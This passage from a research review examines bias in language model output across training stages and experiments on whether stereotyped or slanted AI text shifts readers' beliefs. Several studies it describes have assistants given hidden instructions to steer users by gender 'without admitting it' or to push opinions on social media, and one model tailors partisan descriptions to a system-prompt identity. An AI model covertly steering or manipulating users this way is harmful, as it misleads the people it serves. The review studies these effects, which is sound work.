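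Sampling settings made little difference to the base model, whose output correlated strongly with Dolma under all four settings. Prompt type and sampling setting together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share in every version. That doesn't rule out a shift as small as the one from 60/40 to 64/36, because if women's share had a standard deviation of 20 points, a setting that lowered it by 4 points would explain less than 1% of the variation. Always choosing the most likely word would have had the largest effect, but none of the four settings did that.

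### What later training changes

Thaler and colleagues looked for an explanation in the tuning data. In the instruction examples, 61% of the gendered associations with occupations were male, a more even balance than in Dolma. The preference data pairs accepted answers with rejected ones, and the male lean was 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Training towards the accepted answers could therefore have raised women's share. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by retraining the model on balanced pairs.

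*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026), a newer study, suggests that this explanation is incomplete. It compared the base version of OLMo 3 with the versions produced by instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Each version wrote short life stories of people in 15 occupations. For half of the 19,200 stories, the prompt didn't specify the person's gender, and a classifier identified which gender the model had chosen.

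Each training stage raised the odds that a character was female. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning, 2.77 times after preference tuning and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If 40% of the base model's characters had been women, these ratios would raise the share to about 61%, 65% and 68%. Occupational stereotypes persisted, although women were generally overrepresented relative to their share of the US workforce, except in the most heavily male-dominated jobs.

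The instruction data doesn't explain the shift. It contains only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appear mainly with men. Gadhia and colleagues did not analyse the preference pairs in the same way, so those may have contributed to the later rise, but the largest increase came before the model was trained on them.

Although female characters became more common, stories about women gained less variety than stories about men. When the prompt stated the person's gender, tuning increased the variation among stories about men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, depending on the stage. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 after instruction tuning and was no longer significant after the next two stages. Counting female characters would miss this difference, which is arguably more relevant to persuasive messages, where the model is given information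 about the reader and the concern is what it writes for them.

Yahia and colleagues found that bias scores changed little after pretraining. This doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, because the two studies measured different things. A model can write many more women into every job and still prefer the sentence that fits the stereotype.

Yahia and colleagues also used activation patching to locate the bias inside the models. They added random noise to the model's internal representation of the group word, such as "Italy", to disrupt the preference for "lazy" over "diligent". They then restored the original activity at one place at a time and measured how much of the preference returned. If the preference is normally 0.5, falls to 0.1 with the noise and rises to 0.4 after one place is restored, that place accounts for (0.4 − 0.1)/(0.5 − 0.1), or 75% of the effect. They also copied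 activity between base and tuned versions of the same model and found that tuning largely preserved the parts responsible for the bias. Thaler and colleagues' results for manual jobs are consistent with this, since tuning changed the numbers much more than the ordering.

### Covert bias

Covert bias shows in a model's choices or wording even though the model rejects it when asked. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, looked for it in eight tuned models, including GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models. One standard bias test includes questions about two people that can't be answered from the information given, and GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

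The researchers then gave the models lists of words and asked them to write one of two labels, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. They scored the answers as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)} + \frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)} - 1$$

where *N*(*a*, *X*ₐ) is the number of times label *a* went to a word that the stereotype links with it. In one reply, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven arts and humanities subjects and "boy" after five of seven science subjects, which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In another it wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, for the maximum score of 1. Across the models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes that Bai and colleagues tested appeared in the answers.

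A second test measured bias in decisions. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. In a combined version of the two tests, each extra point of word-association bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same reply, so its word choices could have influenced the decision that followed.

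Because these tests force the model to choose, their scores are a poor guide to the size of a bias. If the model nearly always writes the likelier word, a slight bias can decide every answer, as in the sampling example. Bai and colleagues caution against comparing the scores with those from tests of people's implicit bias, which rely on reaction times. Bias was also weaker when GPT-4 considered one person at a time. It agreed that female students should study science 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities. Asking for one message to a sister is more like considering one person than like choosing between Julia and Ben, although Pauli and colleagues' separate requests still produced gendered messages.

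All eight models had been tuned, so the study cannot show that the associations existed before tuning. Bai and colleagues suggest that preference tuning may have strengthened them, because it trains the model on people's comparisons of answers. Yahia and colleagues' series of checkpoints is better evidence that bias survives tuning, but it comes from much smaller models.

### Audience details in system prompts

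Bias in a message can come from the system prompt as well as the training text, because a company can add details about the audience there without the user seeing them. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models to describe 50 social groups to members of each of those groups. They named the reader's group either in the system prompt or in the user's message, and a program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, they calculated the difference in score between its most and least negative descriptions.

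The difference was larger with system prompts than with user messages for five of the six models, and almost unchanged for GPT-4o mini. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed most. For example, when the system prompt said the reader was a socialist, it wrote that political centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". For a nationalist, it wrote that they "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When the readers stated their politics in their own messages, it described centrists neutrally to both, as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

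Neumann and colleagues attribute the effect to the position of the information, but they changed the wording along with the position. The system prompt named the reader's group and included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". The user's message contained only a statement of the group, for example "I am a socialist". A model that follows the instruction will write more partisan text wherever the instruction appears, so a fair test of position would use the same sentence in both places.

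The experiment is still relevant to persuasive messages because Pauli and colleagues' system prompt also encouraged the model to adapt to target groups. Such instructions may bring out stereotypes that a plain request would not. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to rank four patients for an organ transplant. When the system prompt said the user was Black, the model swapped two patients in the ranking and replied in an imitation of African American English, although the prompt did not describe how the user spoke.

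Age produces similar differences. A post on the blog of the journal Big Data & Society (2026) describes chatbots that, for similar functions, offered younger users "tips" and creativity but older users "assistance" and simplification.

Giving the model itself an identity, or persona, is a different intervention. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) had six open models write short texts as one of 11 personas, such as a socialist or a Baby Boomer, or as an ordinary assistant. The texts were about people who fit a stereotype (a German who is always on time), contradict it (a German who is not) or have an unrelated trait. People tend to describe behaviour in more abstract terms when it fits a stereotype, so the researchers measured how abstract the texts were.

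The personas changed the surface wording, but both the personas and the trait had little effect on abstraction. Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that all the texts were stereotyped, but the result is ambiguous because an unbiased writer would also describe the punctual German and the late one in equally abstract terms. Their human baseline doesn't resolve this ambiguity because it consists of Reddit comments in which people describe stereotypes that are true of themselves, which is a different task from describing somebody else.

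### Comparisons with human writing

Reports that ChatGPT stereotypes more than people do are based on a 2026 article by Alexandra Wölfle and Desiree Schmuck in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports*, which covers warmth and competence in ratings, stories and images. According to Lee, in *Are Bots More Biased Than Humans?*, women and men differed more in ChatGPT's output than in human-generated content. This is evidence about how ChatGPT portrays women and men, not how it addresses them, and it compares ChatGPT's output with human writing, not with the training text.

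In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models complete roughly 23,800 stories about animals whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The models often avoided gender or used "it", but 40.6% of the stories had masculine characters and only 2.2% had feminine ones. People given the same prompt wrote more female characters than the models did, according to ScienceAlert's *Virtually Absent AI Models Practically Erase Female Characters From Kids Stories*.

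OLMo 3 overrepresented women in most jobs, while these models left out female animals almost entirely. A model can therefore overrepresent females in one kind of writing and underrepresent them in another, so a result about stories or occupations doesn't predict what it will write in a donation appeal.

Comparisons between models and people have given mixed results. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) reports that models' stereotypes resemble those found in a new survey of people. *The Hidden Logic Behind AI’s Judgments of People* (2026), a summary of research from Hebrew University, reports that models' judgements of people are often more extreme than human ones but vary a good deal from model to model.

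Some studies use real-world statistics as a baseline instead of human writing, as Gadhia and colleagues did with US employment figures. In-Mind's *Blaming the biased bot?* points out that this works for occupations but not for character traits, because no census records them. Persuasive messages have the same problem, since nobody has counted how many sisters would rather hear about a career than about quality time. The training text and human-written messages are therefore more practical baselines.

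### The argument that models amplify human bias

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji make the much broader claim that models amplify human bias rather than merely mirror it, that alignment training hides the bias without removing it, and that the bias grows with each generation of models. They argue that people then adopt the bias and pass it on to the next model through new text. If they are right, cleaner training text would help but would not be enough.

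For the claim about amplification, they write that studies "typically find" larger effects in model output than in the training data and the people who produced it. They cite five works:

- one on judgements about speakers of African American English
- one on reading character from faces
- one on cognitive dissonance in GPT-4o
- one on moral decisions
- one on images generated from text

None of these studies concerns messages tailored to a group. The dialect study comes closest because it deals with social stereotypes in language. Marin-Llobet and colleagues report that the stereotypes behind the models' judgements were more negative than anything people now willingly say. But people may hold views they don't express, so this comparison could make the models look more biased relative to people than they are.

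A more basic difficulty in comparing models with their training data is lack of access to that data. Marin-Llobet and colleagues say later in the same article that outside researchers did nearly all of this work without such access, so most of it can support only the comparison with people.

*AI and Online Images Are Reflecting Flawed Views of Working Women* (Reese, 2025) describes a study in which ChatGPT wrote more than 34,500 résumés and made women younger and less experienced than men. The researchers found that online images and videos also portray women as younger. The internet is therefore a likely source of the bias, but Douglas Guilbeault, one of the researchers, says AI companies are so secretive that it is nearly impossible to know exactly how ChatGPT picked it up.

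For models whose training text is open, the evidence that they amplify its bias is mixed. OLMo 7B's base version exaggerated the shortage of women in Dolma, but its tuned versions reversed it. Marin-Llobet and colleagues could reply that women's share is an overt measure and that the covert associations remain. Yahia and colleagues' results support this, but the associations could remain without having grown.

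The claim that each generation is more biased also goes beyond one of its sources. Bai and colleagues found stronger word associations in larger models, but a larger model is not necessarily a newer one, and they found no relationship between size and biased decisions.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues make a better argument with research in which models developed preferences between invented groups. No text about those groups existed, and differences in the candidates' quality could not explain the preferences, so cleaner data would not have removed a stereotype about them. However, the models were choosing candidates, and a model may behave differently when it writes to a brother or a sister.

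### A study that would trace the bias in persuasive messages

None of the audits of persuasive messages traced its findings to training text. Pauli and colleagues, Islam, and Yilmaz and Ashqar all used models from companies that do not release their full pretraining data. A fully open model such as OLMo 3 would make the study possible, and it could go as follows:

1. **Choose one measure in advance.** It could be whether a message gives the reader a career-related reason to learn a language.
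2. **Find comparable text.** The researchers would search the pretraining, instruction and preference data for letters, emails and advertisements addressed to men or women. Text about men or women is not enough, and the search would need a classifier trained to recognise the addressee, as Dinan and colleagues' results suggest.
3. **Measure every stage in the same way.** Each version of the model would continue the same unfinished emails to brothers and sisters at temperature 1. The tuned versions would also answer ordinary requests at the temperature that people normally use, which would separate the effects of training, prompt format and sampling.
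4. **Collect human messages.** People would answer the same requests, some writing to their own gender and some to the other.
5. **Change the data and retrain.** The researchers would balance the career reasons in the messages they had found, train several copies of a small model from different starting points, and compare them with copies trained on the original text.

The study would need a lot of messages. Suppose the base model gives career reasons in 60% of messages to brothers and 40% of messages to sisters, and the tuned model does so in 65% and 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this 10-point growth at the 5% level, the researchers would need about

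$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.24+0.24+0.2275+0.2275)}{0.10^2} \approx 730$$

messages per gender from each version, spread over many different requests. The four numbers in the second bracket are *p*(1 − *p*) for the four percentages.

Retraining takes the most compute, but without it the study would only show that the training text and the model's messages are biased in the same direction. It also needs a control, because any change to the data can shift a model's output. Some copies of the model should therefore be trained on text with the same number of randomly chosen edits. If balancing the career reasons narrows the gap between brothers and sisters and the random edits do not, the imbalance in the training text helped cause the gap.

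## Testing whether stereotyped output changes readers' beliefs about groups

To test whether stereotyped text changes what people believe about a group, researchers need to ask people about that group before they read the text and again after it is removed from the screen. In between, they randomly assign people to read stereotyped, neutral or counter-stereotypical text. Counter-stereotypical text gives a group the traits that the stereotype assigns to another group, for example by describing sisters as ambitious.

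In the earlier invented example, the gap in rated ambition between brothers and sisters grew from 5 points to 12 after a batch of messages. The messages may not have caused the whole rise, because people's answers can change simply from thinking about a question twice. If readers of neutral messages go from 5 points to 8, the effect of the stereotype is

$$(12 - 5) - (8 - 5) = 4 \text{ points}$$

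The counter-stereotypical messages help to separate the effect of the stereotype from the effect of raising the topic of gender. If messages about ambitious sisters also widened the gap, the cause would more likely be the attention to gender than the traits the messages mentioned.

Researchers need to remove the text before measuring beliefs a second time, because people who can still see it may draw on it in their answers without having changed their beliefs. Asking again a few weeks later would show whether any change lasted.

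### Judging strangers with advice on the screen

Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, used most of this design in four online experiments with 782 adults. Participants first looked at photographs of 12 male and 12 female strangers and chose from a list the traits that best fitted their first impression of each. Earlier raters had scored all 48 traits used on a 5-point scale, from strongly associated with the female stereotype to strongly associated with the male one. A participant's bias is the average score of the traits they chose for men minus the average score of those they chose for women.

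Participants then received advice while judging 24 new faces. They thought the advice came from an AI that had worked out each person's character from the photograph, but the researchers had prepared it beforehand. In the first two experiments, each list contained two traits typical of the male stereotype, two typical of the female one and two neutral ones, and the advice highlighted two of the six. Reinforcing advice highlighted male-typical traits for men and female-typical traits for women, and challenging advice did the reverse. Participants could ignore the highlighting.

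Every group was biased before it got any advice. Reinforcing advice increased the bias, and challenging advice reversed it, so that people chose more male-typical traits for women than for men. The increase is magnification relative to the person's own earlier view.

To compare the two kinds of advice, Allan and colleagues divided the bias in people's choices by the bias available in the advice:

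$$\text{share passed on} = \frac{\text{chosen traits: men's average} - \text{women's average}}{\text{advised traits: men's average} - \text{women's average}}$$

Suppose the advised traits average 4.2 for men and 1.8 for women, a difference of 2.4. A participant whose own choices average 3.6 for men and 2.5 for women has a bias of 1.1, so the share passed on is 1.1/2.4, or 0.46. The average share for reinforcing advice in the second experiment was also 0.46.

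| Experiment | Participants | Form of the advice | Reinforcing | Challenging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | Two highlighted traits | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 191 | Two highlighted traits | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 192 | Description by GPT-3.5, mostly using the exact traits | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 196 | Description by GPT-3.5, free to paraphrase | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The first experiment also had two groups whose advice paired one gendered trait with a neutral one, and their shares were almost the same (0.38 and 0.21). The difference between reinforcing and challenging advice was significant in the first two experiments but not in the third (p = 0.26) or fourth (p = 0.09).

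Allan and colleagues conclude that advice that challenges gender stereotypes is less persuasive, especially when it is about men. Participants followed advice about women equally often whether or not it fitted the stereotype, but they were less willing to assign female-typical traits to men.

The shares support this conclusion less strongly than they appear to, because the calculation doesn't subtract people's starting bias. Let *b* be the starting bias as a share of the available bias. In the second experiment, reinforcing advice moved people by 0.46 − *b*, while challenging advice first had to cancel the starting bias and so moved them by 0.29 + *b*. The two shifts are equal when *b* is 0.085, and if *b* was higher, challenging advice moved people further. Allan and colleagues have published their data, so others can redo the comparison with the starting bias subtracted.

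### Descriptions written by GPT-3.5

The third and fourth experiments replaced the highlighting with short descriptions written by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. For each face, the researchers gave the model three traits and asked for about 30 words on the person's character, without gendered pronouns or any mention of looks. Participants then chose three traits from a list of nine. Some participants read neutral descriptions, so these experiments included all three kinds of text.

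In the third experiment, the researchers kept asking GPT-3.5 for new descriptions until most of them used the traits word for word. Participants could therefore have followed the advice by matching words in the description with words on the list. The fourth experiment makes that explanation less likely. GPT-3.5 could paraphrase, and its male-typical descriptions kept only about one of the three traits on average, yet reinforcing descriptions passed on the same share of the bias.

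Neutral descriptions removed the participants' bias in the third experiment, but a significant bias remained in the fourth, where people chose the neutral traits less often.

Allan and colleagues also report that GPT-3.5's descriptions passed on challenging advice better than highlighting did (0.45 against 0.29). But these results come from separate experiments that recruited people from different sites and had them choose different numbers of traits, so something other than the descriptions could explain the improvement.

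They go further and conclude that, without safeguards, GPT-3.5's output amplifies people's bias. But GPT-3.5 did not choose the traits, so the experiments show how people respond to stereotyped descriptions, not how often the model would write them for an ordinary user.

In all four experiments, the advice stayed on the screen while people made their choices, and there was no later round without it. A participant who believed that an AI had analysed the face also had a fairly good reason to follow the advice, and could do so for 24 strangers without changing their views of men and women. The results are good evidence that stereotyped advice influences judgements, but they don't show a lasting change in belief.

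### Choosing job candidates with biased advice

The same problem affects a larger experiment on hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people in the United States read résumés for 16 jobs and chose three of five candidates to interview. One candidate was plainly unqualified. The other four had equally good résumés; two were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. All the candidates had men's names. Participants who chose three qualified candidates therefore had to favour one race, and the researchers dropped any round in which a participant picked the unqualified candidate.

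Each participant did one round without advice and then three with recommendations from a simulated AI. After exclusions, 1,526 rounds remained. The table gives the estimated probability that a participant chose more White candidates than others.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 41.4% |
| One candidate of each race | 48.8% | 53.7% |
| Always in line with the stereotype | 90.4% | 13.8% |
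| Always against the stereotype | 9.3% | 84.8% |

The stereotype here links White people with high-status jobs, so recommendations in line with it favoured White candidates for those jobs and the other candidates for low-status ones. People followed the recommendations in both directions. They also followed a milder bias, which the researchers copied from three real language models' rankings of the résumés. For high-status jobs, the milder recommendations favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

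These shifts are large partly because participants lost nothing by following the advice. The résumés were equally good, participants had four minutes, and they had to favour somebody. The 90% figure therefore doesn't indicate how often people would follow biased advice against a clearly stronger candidate.

People's choices also seem to have changed largely independently of their beliefs. Participants took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how closely people link two ideas (here, race and status), and answered direct questions about how competent they thought each racial group was. Neither measure helped predict their choices. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor quality were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the recommendations always went against the stereotype.

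Wilson and colleagues also report that taking the association test first can make people 13% more likely to select candidates who don't fit the stereotype. None of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant, so the finding is tentative and needs further research.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people who work with AI "tend to adopt model biases as their own". The experiment shows that people follow biased recommendations, but adopting a bias would mean continuing to choose that way once the recommendations stop. Participants always did the round without advice first, so the experiment can't show whether their choices stayed biased afterward.

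The data might still contain a partial answer. Participants were randomly assigned biased advice that always leaned either towards the stereotype or against it, and they answered the direct questions about racial groups at the end, after the recommendations were gone. Wilson and colleagues used the answers to predict hiring choices. Comparing the answers of participants who saw each kind of advice would be a simple test of whether the advice had also changed what people believed.

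### After the advice or images have gone

*When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a biased AI helped people decide how much to bid for a rental house. When the AI explained its suggestions, people's bids became more biased against Black hosts, but the effect did not persist after the suggestions stopped.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found an effect that persisted after exposure to the material ended. They asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for photographs of a financial manager, and 85% of the images showed White men. In the United States, men of all races make up 44.3% of financial managers.

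People then saw photographs of six real faces at a time (a man and a woman from each of three racial groups) and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, then looked at a series of the generated images in sets of three for 1.5 seconds each, and then repeated the task with the generated images gone. A second group looked at fractals (abstract patterns) instead.

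| Images between the two rounds | Chose the White man before | Chose the White man after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's financial managers | 32.4% | 38.2% |
| Fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% |

One group chose White men 5.8 percentage points more often than before and the other chose them 1.1 points less often, so the estimated effect is about 7 points. With about 50 people in each group, the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1 to 13 points), but Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect in a follow-up experiment.

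This experiment comes closer to measuring belief than the studies of advice do, because the second round used none of the generated images and asked about a group of people in general. But the second round came straight after the images, and Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the effect lasts. The experiment also had no counter-stereotypical images, such as Black women as financial managers. The fractals control for repeating the task, but not for looking at faces or thinking about finance. And a photograph shows race and gender at a glance, whereas a message about fun and quality time only hints at a view of women.

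### Copying, learning and the source of a message

Glickman and Sharot ran another experiment that separates copying an AI from learning its bias, using a task unrelated to social groups. People looked briefly at a set of 12 faces and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier, but an initial group of 50 people answered "sad" 53.1% of the time. An image-recognition program trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, answering "sad" 65.3% of the time.

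New participants first gave their own answer to each set of faces, then saw the program's answer and could switch. The first answer is the important measure because they couldn't have copied it from the program. Over 300 sets, first answers were "sad" 56.3% of the time on average, up from 49.9% before participants had seen any of the program's answers. In the last block, the figure reached 61.4%.

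Other groups did the same task with answers from people instead of the program, or with a false label on the source:

| True source of the answers | What participants were told | Switched when the source disagreed | Rise in "sad" first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Program | 32.7% | 6.4 points |
| Program | Person | 16.8% | 3.9 points |
| People | Program | 31.8% | 2.5 points |
| People | Person | 11.3% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

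People learned most from the program when they knew it was a program. Someone who receives an invitation from a sibling will usually assume the sibling wrote it, so a stereotype in it might influence them less than the same stereotype in a chatbot's reply. This is only a guess, because people may respond differently to a sibling than to an anonymous stranger, and judging expressions is a different task from judging women.

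People are also poor at judging how much this kind of bias influences them. In a third task, where participants estimated the direction of moving dots, they thought an accurate program had influenced them more than a biased one, although both had influenced them equally. Researchers therefore can't replace the before-and-after measurement with asking readers whether a message changed their minds.

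### A chatbot that states the stereotype outright

Advice and images leave people to draw their own conclusions about a group, but a chatbot can also assert a stereotype directly. In *Stereo-typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2024), 990 people used a chatbot that endorsed the false claim that men outperform women in mathematics. Some saw the reply with the typing animation that many chatbots use, and the others saw it without the animation.

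The animation made women more likely to believe the stereotype and more willing to share it. *Stereo-Typing* (Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues, 2025), a conference poster on the same experiment, reports that the effect on women's belief was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

But everybody in the experiment read the stereotype, so the comparison shows the effect of the animation, not of the claim. The chatbot may have convinced some women in both groups and the animation a few more, or the claim may have annoyed women in both groups and the animation made it less annoying. Telling these apart would take a third group whose chatbot talked about something else.

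*Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* reports four experiments on the same question with 2,774 US adults. Politically conservative women rated the mathematics stereotype as more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features. Liberal women and conservative men did not. In the last experiment, the chatbot gave a different gender stereotype that liberals are more inclined to believe, and its lifelike features influenced liberal women indirectly.

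The effect was indirect in that the lifelike features made the chatbot seem to have a mind and to be more trustworthy, and women who saw it that way believed the stereotype more. This is weaker evidence than a direct effect would be, because the researchers controlled which chatbot each woman saw but not how much she trusted it. Some other difference between women who trusted it and women who didn't could explain the link between trust and belief in the stereotype.

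*Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes* suggests that a woman's belief in a stereotype strengthens only when the stereotype both threatens her own group and fits her politics. The researchers call this speculation, but their results are compatible with it. If they are right, averaging over all readers could hide the effect, because only a minority would change their beliefs. Researchers testing persuasive messages should therefore record readers' politics and earlier beliefs, and specify in advance which groups they will compare.

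### Readers who notice the bias

If trust makes a stereotype more believable, a reader who recognises the stereotype and loses trust should be harder to influence. Petzel and Sowerby (2025), in *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions*, tested in three preregistered experiments how prejudiced output affects trust. Participants viewed exchanges with ChatGPT that either treated groups equally or showed prejudice through salaries that differed by race or gender.

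Black Americans and women trusted language models more after seeing the unbiased exchanges than after seeing the prejudiced ones, and those who trusted the models more were also more willing to use them. By contrast, White Americans were more likely to want to use the models when the prejudice matched their own implicit racial bias, and men were more likely to when it matched their implicit gender bias.

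This means a stereotyped message can fail with the people it describes. An employee who softens a request for a pay rise because the boss is a woman might lose the boss's goodwill if she notices. But Petzel and Sowerby measured trust in language models, whereas a boss who thinks the employee wrote the email would presumably blame the employee. Their examples were also easy to recognise, since a difference in salary is obvious when the two figures are side by side, but the boss sees only the email sent to her and has no other version to compare it with.

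Stereotypes that look harmless seem to provoke less resistance. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) studied how people choose among AI-generated images. According to a summary of the article, people made fewer biased choices when less of the content was stereotyped, but awareness of the problem was not enough to stop them from choosing harmless stereotypes. If the same applies to text, a user who asks a model for several drafts may reject one that insults women and keep one that invites a sister to have fun. The drafts the model offers would then affect which message the user sends, even if the user's beliefs stayed the same.

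### Agentic and communal wording

None of these experiments isolates the contrast between agentic and communal language that the audits report. Counts of such words in job advertisements don't show how readers respond to them. An experiment could isolate the contrast by showing applicants the same job described in agentic and in communal wording. Even then, a woman who found the agentic version less appealing might be reacting to the workplace it suggests, without changing her beliefs about women.

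In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether agentic and communal wording passes from a model to the people who write with it. They asked 123 university students to write a career plan for an invented graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, and others had help from Llama 3.3, the model that wrote the sibling messages. They instructed one version of the assistant to rely on the graduate's experience and skills, and another to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones without admitting it.

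A classifier then labelled each sentence of the plans as agentic or communal. The researchers also checked whether the graduate's gender makes up more than 60% of US workers in the recommended job.

| Help with writing | Agentic sentences about men | Agentic sentences about women | Jobs that fit the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 63.2% | 45.0% |
| Neutral assistant | 67.6% | 64.4% | 39.0% |
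| Biased assistant | 72.3% | 48.1% | 71.4% |

The biased assistant led students to write far less agentically about women but made little difference to what they wrote about men. None of the 42 students who used it noticed anything unusual. They rated its influence on their recommendations at 3.50 out of 5, slightly lower than the 3.71 that users of the neutral assistant gave theirs.

The starting bias matters here, as it does in the trait experiments. On its own, the biased assistant wrote plans with a gap of 34 points between men and women. The students who used it had a gap of 24 points, which suggests that about 70% of the bias passed to them. But students who wrote alone already had a gap of about 12 points. Subtracting that existing gap lowers the estimate to about 36%.

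Hossain and colleagues say the gap was significantly larger with the biased assistant than in either of the other groups. The comparison with the neutral assistant supports this, but the comparison with unassisted students is less certain. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the gap was 12.5 points larger with the biased assistant than among unassisted students, with a standard error of about 7.3 (p ≈ 0.09). The evidence is somewhat stronger from the women's plans alone (p = 0.037) and from the recommended jobs (p = 0.024).

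The experiment does not show whether the students' beliefs changed, because they wrote with the assistant in front of them. A student who reused its sentences would produce the same gap without thinking any differently about women. Nobody asked the students afterwards what they believed about men's and women's abilities. The assistant was also deliberately biased, so an ordinary one would probably have less effect.

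People also reject some of what a model suggests. Baumler and Daumé had 414 people write short stories, some of them with next-word suggestions like those on a phone. For each story, the suggestions either always followed a stereotype (a doctor is "he") or always contradicted it (a doctor is "she"). Suggestions that contradicted the stereotype increased the number of counter-stereotypical stories in some scenarios, but people rejected these suggestions much more often than stereotyped ones. Even with these suggestions, stereotyped stories were at least as common as counter-stereotypical ones in every scenario.

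The suggestions affected the gender of a character in a given job more clearly than they affected personality traits, such as whether a man or a woman is trustworthy. This matters for persuasive messages because warmth and assertiveness are also personality traits. Stories often leave a character's traits vague, which makes any effect on them harder to detect.

### Testing the messages from the audits

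Both Pauli and colleagues and Islam audited messages without testing them on readers. The effects of these messages would be harder to test than those of advice about strangers. A sister who receives a message about fun never sees that her brother's was about careers, and one message is unlikely to teach her much about men and women. Any effect probably comes from many messages that appeal to the same side of her, and it may change how she sees herself before it changes how she sees women.

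The audits nevertheless supply most of the material for an experiment. Some women could read 20 messages that a model wrote for women. Others could read the 20 that it wrote for men in reply to the same requests, with words such as "brother" changed to "sister". This second set would be the counter-stereotypical text, matched to the first in topic. Messages from requests that never mentioned gender would be the neutral text. Men would read the corresponding sets. Before and after reading, everyone would rate how ambitious and how warm they consider men, women and themselves, with enough unrelated questions mixed in to disguise the purpose.

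A separate experiment should test senders, such as a fundraiser who uses a model to write to hundreds of men and women. Unlike the recipients, the fundraiser repeatedly sees the messages to men and the messages to women side by side, and so has far more opportunity to learn how they differ.

Either experiment would need more people than most of the studies above had in each group. By the formula used earlier for the climate messages, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 390 people per group. Measuring beliefs beforehand reduces this number, because the researchers can allow for where each person started. If the earlier and later answers have a correlation of *r*, the number needed is

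$$n \approx \frac{15.7}{0.2^2}\,(1 - r^2)$$

With a correlation of 0.7, the study would need about 200 people per group, or 600 for the three kinds of text. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would take four times as many. If only some readers respond, as in the mathematics experiments, each subgroup the researchers want to compare would need to be that large.

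## Testing whether slanted output changes opinions on public issues

Several experiments on text that takes a side on an issue, such as a carbon tax, measured opinions after the text was no longer on screen, so they can show whether a model's text changes what people think. Most of the experiments on stereotypes did not measure opinions at that point.

None of these studies varied how the text portrayed a group. Hossain and colleagues cite some of this work as background to their study of gendered career plans, but the size of an effect on opinions about an issue is a poor predictor of the effect on beliefs about a group. This is because many people who have no settled view on an issue such as universal basic income have a lifetime's experience of men and women.

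### Autocomplete that takes a side

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant was based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and hidden instructions made it argue either that social media is good or that social media is bad. Everyone then answered a survey without the assistant.

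Among people who wrote alone, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those whose assistant favoured it. That difference is 0.22 standard deviations. An assistant critical of social media moved opinions 0.19 standard deviations the other way, so merely having an assistant can't explain both shifts.

The researchers waited until the end to ask what people had thought before the task, because stating a view beforehand might have made people stick to it. Those answers also leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations, so people may have misremembered their earlier views, or the groups may have differed slightly from the start.

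Some of the same researchers addressed this problem in a larger study, published in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) summarises both for the news site PsyPost.

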